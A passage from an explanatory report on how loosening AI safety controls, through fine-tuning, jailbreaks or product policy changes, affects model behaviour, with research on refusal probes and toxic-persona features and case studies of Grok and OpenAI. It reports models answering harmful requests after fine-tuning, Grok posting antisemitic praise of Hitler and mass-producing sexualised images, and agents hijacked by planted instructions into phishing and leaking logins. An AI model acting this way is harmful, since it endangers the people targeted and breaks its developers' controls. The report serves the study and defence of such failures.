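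The signal had weakened at a slightly later point, after the fixed markers that separate the request from the reply. In the models whose refusals had weakened, the gap between harmful and harmless requests at this point, relative to the spread of the scores, was a median of 38% of the gap in the original model. In the other models it was 87%. With the original cutoff, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this point, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The more a model's compliance had risen, the smaller the remaining gap (rank correlation of -0.87).

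In one test, a Llama model was asked how to rob a bank. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one, the request scored 1.02 just before the model replied. After training on everyday instructions, the score fell to 0.52 and the model began planning the robbery. After training on maths problems, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

Recognition did weaken somewhat. The near-perfect scores arose partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from collections not used to train the probes, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the reply. A probe for request length also lost accuracy just before the reply, so fine-tuning disturbs activations there more generally. Probes can detect information that the model doesn't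 use, so Cao and colleagues make no claim about cause.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also attributes the failure to refuse harmful requests to a fragile link between the model's internal representation of harm and its output. Two Llama versions complied with no harmful requests before training on only 100 harmless examples, and with 60% and 86% of them afterward. Other abilities the models had acquired, such as answering science questions, deteriorated much less.

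Fine-tuning may instead damage the mechanism behind refusals. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) trained a Llama model on ten harmful examples. As its compliance rose, the directions that control refusal shifted, and harmful requests activated the original directions less strongly. When the researchers penalised such changes during fine-tuning, models stayed about as safe as the originals. This intervention gives better evidence of cause than a probe can.

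The two accounts are compatible, since a model could keep its representation of harm while its refusal directions move. Cao and colleagues fitted new probes to the fine-tuned models and recovered some of the lost separation before the reply, but only up to 67% of the original, so part of the signal had moved and part had been lost.

### A shared weight and a separate one

A toy example shows how a model can refuse less across many subjects while still recognizing harmful requests. Suppose the model gives each request a harm score from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight that starts at 1, and refuses if the result is above 0.5. The developer wants the model to answer borderline hacking questions, and can lower either the weight that all subjects share or a separate weight for hacking.

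| Request | Harm score | Original weight of 1 | Shared weight cut to 0.7 | Only hacking weight cut to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, borderline | 0.60 | 0.60, refuses | 0.42, answers | 0.42, answers |
| Hacking, flagrant | 0.90 | 0.90, refuses | 0.63, refuses | 0.63, refuses |
| Fraud, borderline | 0.65 | 0.65, refuses | 0.46, answers | 0.65, refuses |
| Fraud, flagrant | 0.95 | 0.95, refuses | 0.67, refuses | 0.95, refuses |
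| Privacy, borderline | 0.55 | 0.55, refuses | 0.39, answers | 0.55, refuses |
| Privacy, flagrant | 0.80 | 0.80, refuses | 0.56, refuses | 0.80, refuses |

Cutting the shared weight produces the change the developer wanted on hacking, but it also flips the model's decisions on borderline requests about fraud and privacy. The harm scores stay the same throughout, so a probe that read them would detect no change. Cutting only the hacking weight does not affect the other subjects.

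A small cut can also cause a threshold jump in behaviour if many requests have similar scores, even though the mechanism changes smoothly. For example, if a hundred requests score between 0.85 and 0.90, the model refuses all of them at a shared weight of 0.60 and answers all of them at 0.55.

Real models can have something like separate weights for different kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied a Gemma model's refusals of harmful requests and of questions about itself, such as what its system prompt says. Switching off features associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, but refusals of questions about the model stayed at 100%. Switching off the features for questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%.

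The second result is weaker than it looks, because the model mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers and disclosed little more than before. Each test used only 10 to 20 prompts per category. Switching off the harm features at a later layer affected how the model responded to questions about itself, so the separation also depends on the layer. Harmful requests and questions about the model are also less alike than hacking and fraud, which both involve harm.

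The toy model is also too simple in assuming that the requests that get through always have the lowest harm scores. In Cao and colleagues' models, the original scores just before the reply poorly predicted which requests would get through (AUROC 0.45 to 0.68). Training the Llama model on everyday instructions changed the scores of different requests by different amounts. The score for a request for email-scraping tools fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, though the model still declined it, and the score for one about stealing personal information hardly changed. A developer who retests only borderline requests after loosening controls could therefore miss some clearly harmful ones that the model now answers.

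### Training that changes the character

Wang and colleagues proposed that emergent misalignment occurs because training changes which character, or persona, the model plays. This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code would praise Nazis, which weaker refusals don't explain. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into features, to find about two million features, each active in only some texts. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and tested what each one did.

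The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Turning it up in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and turning it down in misaligned versions largely removed the bad behaviour. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm. The toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce errors.

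Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Dangerous advice about car repairs is more likely to come from a villain or a joker than from a helpful assistant, so strengthening such a character is an easy way to fit the bad examples. The model then shows the character's other habits too. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

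The toxic feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. An apparent threshold in behaviour can thus be the late, visible part of a gradual internal change.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features that had become less active after the bad training. Many of them concern explaining things or giving advice. One, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is most active at the marker that opens each of the model's replies. Turning it back up reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent. Turning such features down in the original model had a much smaller effect. Turning down the assistant feature made its answers whimsical and abstract.

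OpenAI concludes that the persona features drive misalignment, whereas the assistant features protect against it. If so, weakening a protection does not make a model malicious unless something also strengthens the malicious character. That fits the behaviour of the helpful-only GPT-4o, which lacked refusal training but misbehaved only in a few narrow areas. The evidence about loosening controls is indirect, though, because the features that OpenAI weakened concern giving help rather than refusing it.

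Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Bad training strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Turning up a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the objection that the "persona" is only a label for whatever changed in a misaligned model. It identifies the relevant structure before any bad training and compares it with random structures of the same size.

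### Whether personas explain the spread

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the persona account may be "more high level and correlational than mechanistic". They looked for simpler causes in the training. Models generally became more misaligned as they fitted their bad examples more closely. Changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learned the examples equally well but was less misaligned.

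The researchers also compared how training changed the activations for the training questions and for unrelated test questions. The two sets shifted in similar directions. When the researchers reconstructed the test shifts from the main training shifts, the cosine similarities were about 0.7 to 0.9. The more a test question's activations had overlapped with those of the training questions before training, the more similarly they shifted. On this account, a lesson spreads because the model represents different questions in overlapping ways and has no examples showing where the lesson doesn't apply.

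The persona experiments turn a feature up or down, so their evidence is more than correlational. They show that a feature can produce or suppress misbehaviour, but not quite that training works through that feature. Zhang and colleagues' evidence about overlapping questions is mostly correlational. They studied it in only two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, used a light form of fine-tuning, and examined one layer at a time.

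The two explanations are compatible, because a persona could be one of the things that different questions have in common. But one result counts against personas as the full explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions also caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones, and it isn't obvious why good chemistry answers would strengthen a villainous persona.

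The overlap account can be used to predict the effects of loosening controls before anyone makes the change. A model's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly it would later do on individual test questions. That is far too little to certify a change as safe, but enough to suggest which subjects to test first. Nobody in these studies tried this method on a deliberate loosening of refusals.

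### Restoring refusal without retraining

If fine-tuning leaves the refusal mechanism intact but weakens the signal that reaches it, strengthening that signal should restore refusals. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues tested this on five models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance (*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, 2026). They edited the weights to reinforce the original model's refusal direction, without further training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the repair. The last column is for an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of text to the request.

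| Model | Plain requests | Requests in the model's own field | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 | 62 → 47 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0 | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 |

The repair worked very well in the Gemma models and less evenly in the Llama ones. Only the Gemma finance model had begun answering many plain harmful requests, so it provides most of the evidence that lost refusals can return. The other improvements were mainly in resisting attacks and refusing specialised requests.

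The repaired models wrongly refused harmless requests only 0.2 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 1.3 points in the Gemma finance model, which also lost five points on a reading test. By contrast, one method of adding the refusal direction while a model runs raised wrongful refusals by 94 points on average. Joad and colleagues saw refusals spread to harmless requests in the same indiscriminate way. Chhabra and colleagues avoided most of this spread by restricting their edit to the part of the computation that responds most strongly to harmful requests.

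In the Llama medical model, the researchers found that the refusal signal had weakened mainly because earlier layers were sending a weaker signal to the layer they repaired. Changes in that layer itself accounted for little of the loss. This supports the view that harmless fine-tuning leaves much of the refusal machinery usable, so a developer that still has the original model can partly reverse an accidental loosening. However, the researchers had to tune the repair separately for each model and did not test it on abliterated ones.

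### The largest closed models

Outsiders can't repeat these tests on the largest closed models, because the companies that run them don't release the weights or activations. OpenAI has done such work on GPT-4o, but that is the company's research on its own model, which dates from 2024. In the studies of refusal, Arditi and colleagues' largest model had 72 billion parameters and Cao and colleagues' had 32 billion. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models above 70 billion parameters, where richer or more redundant circuitry might keep different kinds of refusal more separate. Cao and colleagues also exclude fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and make no claims about the behaviour of models that reason before answering.

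The companies themselves could run such tests with little computation, because Cao and colleagues' probe needs only one pass through the model per request, with no written answer and no second model to judge it. Within each family of fine-tuned models, the probe ranked the versions fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened. But the same reading could correspond to different changes in compliance in different models. Some Gemma versions that had barely become more compliant kept only 42% to 50% of the original separation before the reply, while the largest Qwen model kept 57% to 76% in versions whose compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points. A company would therefore have to calibrate the probe on its own model, using versions whose refusals it had already tested.

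## Jailbreak tests and what they show about temporary loosening

Outsiders can't inspect the largest closed models, but they can attack them through the same chat window that customers use. A successful jailbreak loosens a model's controls for only one conversation, so it is an easy way to test temporary loosening. Researchers can also run this test on newer and more capable models than most fine-tuning studies could use. The forbidden answer is weak evidence about stability, because getting it was the point of the attack. It matters more whether the model also starts doing harm that nobody requested, whether it grants other harmful requests more readily, and whether any of this outlasts the conversation.

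### Compliance and malice

Betley and colleagues' insecure-code study included a comparison group of "jailbroken" models, made by copying an earlier fine-tuning attack. In their replies to the referees of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version of the study published in *Nature*, they write that such an attack makes a model comply with harmful requests but doesn't make it malicious, and that their jailbroken models behaved very differently from those trained on insecure code.

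For example, a jailbroken model might explain how to poison a neighbour's dog, but it would suggest a film to a bored user. A model trained on insecure code tends to refuse the request about the dog but give the bored user harmful advice.

The two kinds of behaviour can differ widely. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, their GPT-4o trained on insecure code kept nearly all its refusals, but its rate of misaligned answers rose by 23 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13 points on their own test of neutral sentences. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o is roughly the reverse case, since it lacked refusal training but misbehaved only in a few narrow areas.

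One of the *Nature* referees doubted that the result was new. Arditi and colleagues had already found a direction shared by many refusals, so the referee thought it unsurprising that narrow training could remove refusals in general. Betley and colleagues replied that refusals concern harmful requests, whereas their models gave harmful answers to harmless ones. Their better argument was that base models became misaligned too. Base models have had no safety training and rarely refuse requests to begin with, so losing refusals can't be the cause of their misalignment.

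The referee objected that the test of base models used a code template much like the training data. Betley and colleagues answered that the harmful content often had nothing to do with code. The objection doesn't apply to the helpful-only GPT-4o, which also became misaligned after bad training and showed it without a code template.

All of these models had altered weights, including the ones that Betley and colleagues call jailbroken, so applying the result to a chatbot under attack is an inference, though a reasonable one. One reason for caution is that jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona activate the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, so they might make the model somewhat malicious as well as compliant.

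### Bad examples in the prompt

Text in a prompt can produce broad misbehaviour without any training. Afonin and colleagues (2025) put examples of bad answers into the prompt and then asked about other subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the examples from medicine and security led to misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, while the examples of insecure code led to none. A referee of Betley and colleagues' paper likewise noted that insecure code had no such effect in that study when the model was shown the code but not trained on it.

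The zero for code is odd because fine-tuning on insecure code can cause as much misalignment as fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after either kind of fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein's explanation is that a weak intervention is enough when the examples are already close in meaning to misalignment. Bad medical advice is openly about hurting people in a way that a flaw in a program is not. This explanation is plausible, but a difference between two subjects is weak evidence for a general rule.

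Afonin and colleagues show that a temporary change can affect a model's behavior widely, but it is less clear that this applies to jailbreaks. According to Betley and colleagues, every dataset known at the time to cause emergent misalignment paired an innocent request with a harmful or sinister answer. In a jailbroken conversation, the user asks for something harmful and gets it. That is closer to Betley and colleagues' control model, which wrote flawed code on request and mostly stayed well behaved. If the pattern holds within a single conversation, a model that has just complied with a harmful request should be less likely to harm an innocent user than one that has just read harmful medical advice given in answer to innocent questions.

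### From one harmful answer to the next

A model computes each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, so granting one harmful request could make it more likely to grant another. Developers take this risk seriously enough to test models against attacks that build up over several turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes simulated attackers who "probe, adapt, and escalate over the course of a conversation", and scores the model on whether its replies meaningfully help someone cause harm. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, reports that the model resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, including over longer interactions.

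These tests can't isolate the effect of having complied once. If an attack succeeds on the eighth message, the earlier answers may have made the model more likely to comply, or the attacker may have learned what works. To separate the two, researchers would need to make the same final request after conversations of equal length in which the model had complied with a harmful request, refused one, or discussed something harmless. If the model complied more often after the first kind of conversation than after the other two, that would be spillover from one request to the next.

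Some indirect evidence suggests that jailbreaking a model for one kind of harm doesn't jailbreak it for every kind. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said that his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. If compliance spread freely within a conversation, the testers could have spent 10 minutes getting a harmful answer on an easy subject and then moved straight on to biology. They are experts looking for the quickest jailbreak, so they presumably would have found that method.

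However, the inference is about the whole product. Companies often add monitors for biological misuse, and these would block a dangerous answer even if the model had become more willing to give it.

A "universal" jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests, can also be mistaken for spillover. The attacker uses the attack on every request, so if it works on a hacking request and then on a fraud request, that doesn't show that answering the first weakened the model's refusals on fraud.

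### After the conversation ends

After a jailbreak, the next conversation starts from the same weights, so the model's tendency to refuse returns in full. Deleting bad examples from a prompt has the same effect. No experiment is needed to show this for a model that keeps no record of earlier conversations, but many products do keep one. A chatbot may save notes about a user, and an agent may leave files that it reads the next day. Either could carry part of a jailbreak forward. OpenAI also trains on material that users provide or generate, so a trace of an attack could in principle reach a later model, although the company filters what it collects.

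The attacker also keeps the jailbreak and can reuse it until the developer blocks it. The developer of an open-weight model can't block it.

Harm can also outlast the conversation even when the change in the model doesn't, because restarting an AI agent does not recall emails it has already sent. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests in which planted instructions hijacked agents in a simulated environment. The agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details.

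If OpenAI detects a jailbreak, the lasting effect for the user may be tighter controls than before. OpenAI's automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Tightening controls after a jailbreak resembles reversing a decision to loosen them, except that OpenAI never made that decision.

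### Whether safeguards have become harder to defeat

The best-defended systems have become much harder to jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to get the first model to answer requests about biological misuse. The second took more than 7 hours and a new attack. Once developed, both attacks worked about equally well. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

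Progress has been very uneven. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that defences were generally weaker outside biology. More capable models were not reliably more robust to attack. Across models in a public attack competition, a standard measure of capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

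CAISI found a similar spread between developers. Under one common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The American government published this as part of a case against relying on Chinese AI, but that purpose is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The 8% figure measures resistance to only one well-known technique, and an expert with several hours might get the American models to comply far more often.

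In spring 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies quoted for subjects other than biology, which may mean that strong protection has spread from biology to hacking. This is only a guess, because the two figures come from different models.

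By July 2026, some safeguards were holding up against outside attackers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol looks much weaker in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests than in FAR.AI's. In OpenAI's tests it refused only 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The results probably differ because OpenAI measured only the model's refusals, which are one layer of the defence, while FAR.AI attacked a product with its other safeguards running.

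OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but can also get in the way of harmless users, who can retry on a less capable model. Jailbreak results therefore need to be read alongside the rate of wrongful refusals.

Official evidence about the newest models may become scarcer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that UK AISI would not get access to test new models from either company. If that happens, the public will depend more on results like OpenAI's 91.5%, which come from a developer attacking its own model.

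### What a success rate measures

A jailbreak test measures how easily someone can defeat a control, while the claim about partial loosening concerns what happens to everything else once part of the control is gone. In the invented example below, an attacker uses a jailbreak to get answers about hacking, then asks about fraud in the same conversation without the jailbreak. The figures are the percentage of requests that each model answers, and the last column covers only conversations in which the attack worked.

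| Model | Hacking, under attack | Fraud, in a fresh conversation | Fraud, after a successful hacking attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 5 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 60 |

A standard test reports only the hacking column, so A and B look equally bad and C looks good. But A shows no spillover, and C, the hardest to break, shows as much as B once it is broken. A high success rate can occur with or without spillover.

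A sudden success is also not evidence of a threshold jump, in which a system's controls give way all at once. An expert may fail for six hours and then find an attack that works on nearly everything, but the expert was searching during those hours, and the model's controls were not gradually weakening. Showing a threshold jump would require testing a series of versions of the same attack, each slightly stronger than the last.

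Success rates are also a poor measure of harm. UK AISI warns that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or useless to a novice. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, but it finished a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, completing 17 of 32 steps on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most capable American models, run with their outer safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps.

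Jailbreak results matter to a developer deciding whether to relax a rule, as OpenAI did when it replaced flat refusals, because they show how much the rule was preventing. Dropping a refusal that an expert can get around in ten minutes gives determined attackers little they didn't already have, though it may still help people who would never have tried. Attackers gain much more if getting around the refusal would have taken seven hours and a new discovery.

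## Companies that loosened the rules on products in use

Laboratory experiments leave out much of what determines what happens when a rule is loosened, such as how many people use the product and whether its owner wants to restore the old rule. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 include these factors. Two involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and two involve OpenAI.

| Case | What the company loosened | What stayed in place | What followed | How fast the company undid it |
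|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's replies, July 2025 | Instructions about tone and political correctness | A condition that claims be well substantiated | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler | About 16 hours |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Rules on sexual content, and who could edit photos | A stated refusal to make illegal images | Millions of sexualised images | Partly, after 8 and 14 days |
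| ChatGPT's adult mode, announced October 2025 | Explicit chats for adults (planned only) | An age check that often erred | Illegal scenarios in development | Shelved after five months, before release |
| OpenAI's partial answers, August 2025 | Flat refusals of borderline requests | A ban on detailed, usable help with harm | More helpful answers, mostly as safe or safer | No known reversal |

### Grok's antisemitic posts

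On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced a significant improvement to Grok, which replies publicly when people tag it on his social network, X. Over that weekend, xAI edited Grok's system prompt. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the new instructions were to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased.

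On 8 July, Grok posted a series of antisemitic remarks. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces some of them to a troll account with the surname Steinberg that had mocked children killed by floods in Texas. Grok remarked on the surname and repeated stereotypes about Jews. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day, and by the afternoon Grok had stopped posting text.

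At the end of the week xAI apologised and gave a different cause, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. The company said that at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday it had changed code upstream of Grok, which revived old instructions it no longer meant to use. They stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm on Tuesday. xAI's engineers ran experiments to find the instructions responsible, and blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. By this account, Grok repeated the hatred in a thread and added to it.

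Before xAI published its explanation, outside experts had mostly blamed the weekend edit and Grok's training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts, and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that one sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds, and that Grok had trained partly on X posts.

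If the weekend edit was responsible, xAI deliberately loosened one rule and the effect went far beyond what the company wanted, which is overshoot. The condition about substantiation was supposed to contain the change but failed to. If the revived code was responsible, the deliberate relaxation may have been harmless, and the episode is better evidence of careless software management than of the effects of loosening rules.

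The timing slightly favours xAI's explanation, because the worst posts came after the code changed, when the weekend edit had already been live for about a day or more. But the edit and the revived lines pushed Grok in the same direction, and both may have been needed to produce those posts. xAI also withdrew them at about the same time, so Grok's later behaviour can't show which one mattered. Settling the question would require running the July version of Grok on the same threads with each set of instructions alone, with both and with neither, which only xAI can do.

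A chatbot can end up praising Hitler even when its developer hasn't loosened its rules, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. Twitter users baited Tay into it within 24 hours of its release. Musk likewise said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", although Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

This was at least the third time in 2025 that a change to Grok's instructions had gone wrong. In February an employee had told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, after what xAI called an unauthorised modification, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. The company then promised to publish its system prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review. If xAI's account of the July incident is right, those promises could not have prevented it,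 because the old instructions came in through code.

A filter on Grok's finished replies might have caught the posts, whichever explanation is right. On the Tuesday night, Grok's account posted that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, which suggests there was no adequate filter before then.

### Grok's image editing

xAI loosened its rules on sexual images over several months. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, report that the company had originally told staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that it wouldn't learn to produce any. By summer 2025 that policy had changed. One person who worked with the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone from the spring onwards, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

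In December the company built the editing tools into X. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) notes that people could not opt out of having their pictures edited. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

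There are two main estimates of how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and used a broader definition that included men and children. It estimated that 65%, or about three million, were sexualised.

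The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few in the sample, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and the Center's category is broader than the legal one. The totals also do not show how many of the edits were non-consensual. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or try to determine consent.

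If Grok was already fulfilling nine out of ten "undress" requests in the spring, a higher compliance rate can't explain most of a fourteenfold rise in images. The 90% figure is one worker's recollection, but it fits the sequence of events. Editing had become easy and public, and the platform's owner was advertising it. Researchers who sent Grok the same prompts before and after December might have found little change in its responses, because the biggest change was in the number of people asking.

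The same point weakens the support that a comparison with Mr. Deepfakes gives to the strong form of the claim about partial relaxation. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums dedicated to fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. X's product, which had some restrictions, produced far more material in nine days. But X has a much larger audience, and making a video takes more work than typing a one-line request for a picture. X would presumably have produced even more with no restrictions at all.

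The remaining safeguards were weak. Musk said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, but X mainly looked for child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which would not include a newly edited photo. X's safety staff had repeatedly warned management about this kind of misuse, Siddiqui and colleagues report, and xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

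On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that nobody could ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The account then did not respond to most requests for pictures of people in bikinis, though it still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to generate sexual images in private.

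Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok's new limits with photos of themselves and one another, The Independent reported in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often telling Grok that the person had not agreed. Grok complied 45 times out of 55 in mid-January and 29 times out of 43 two weeks later. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time, so the technology allowed stricter limits than Grok's.

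The correction was still incomplete months later. In April, Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) cited an NBC finding that Grok was still publicly generating sexualised images of actors and pop stars. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

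xAI had a commercial reason to stop halfway. Average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. That resembles the position of the early winners in Hellman's theory, who do best while a reform is half-finished, although nobody has shown that downloads influenced the decision.

Regulators reacted within days but have been slow to reach conclusions. Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then lifted the blocks after X announced its limits. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, had been narrowed to X's duties on illegal content, and had no provisional finding. Ofcom could fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide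 revenue. It cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. The investigation was still pending in December, by which time the EU had banned apps that undress people in images. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law mentioned Grok. The law required X to assess the risks of its service, but X had in effect decided for itself what the service included.

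### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would let verified adults have erotic conversations. This depended on telling adults from children, which the company planned to do with software that predicts a user's age. If the prediction was uncertain, the system would treat the user as under 18, and adults could then prove their age (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*).

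OpenAI first planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In March it shelved the feature indefinitely. By then the age classifier had misjudged about 12% of cases in internal tests, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a figure of about 10%.

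How alarming this is depends on how many of the errors let children in and how many shut adults out, and neither article gives that split. A classifier that misjudges 120 of 1,000 users, 100 of whom are children, lets in 12 children and shuts out 108 adults if it errs equally often with both groups. It lets in no children if it errs only with adults, and all 100 if it takes every child for an adult. The default to the under-18 version should have shifted the errors towards shutting adults out. But ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so misjudging even a small share of the children could have let in a very large number of them.

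The engineers also had trouble with the model itself, which had earlier been trained to avoid sexual content. The Next Web reports that when they trained it on data that included such content, it also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. This is the kind of spillover one would expect from the fine-tuning experiments, and it followed a deliberate loosening at a leading company. However, the article gives no rates, and the training data may have contained such scenarios, in which case better-chosen data might have avoided much of the problem.

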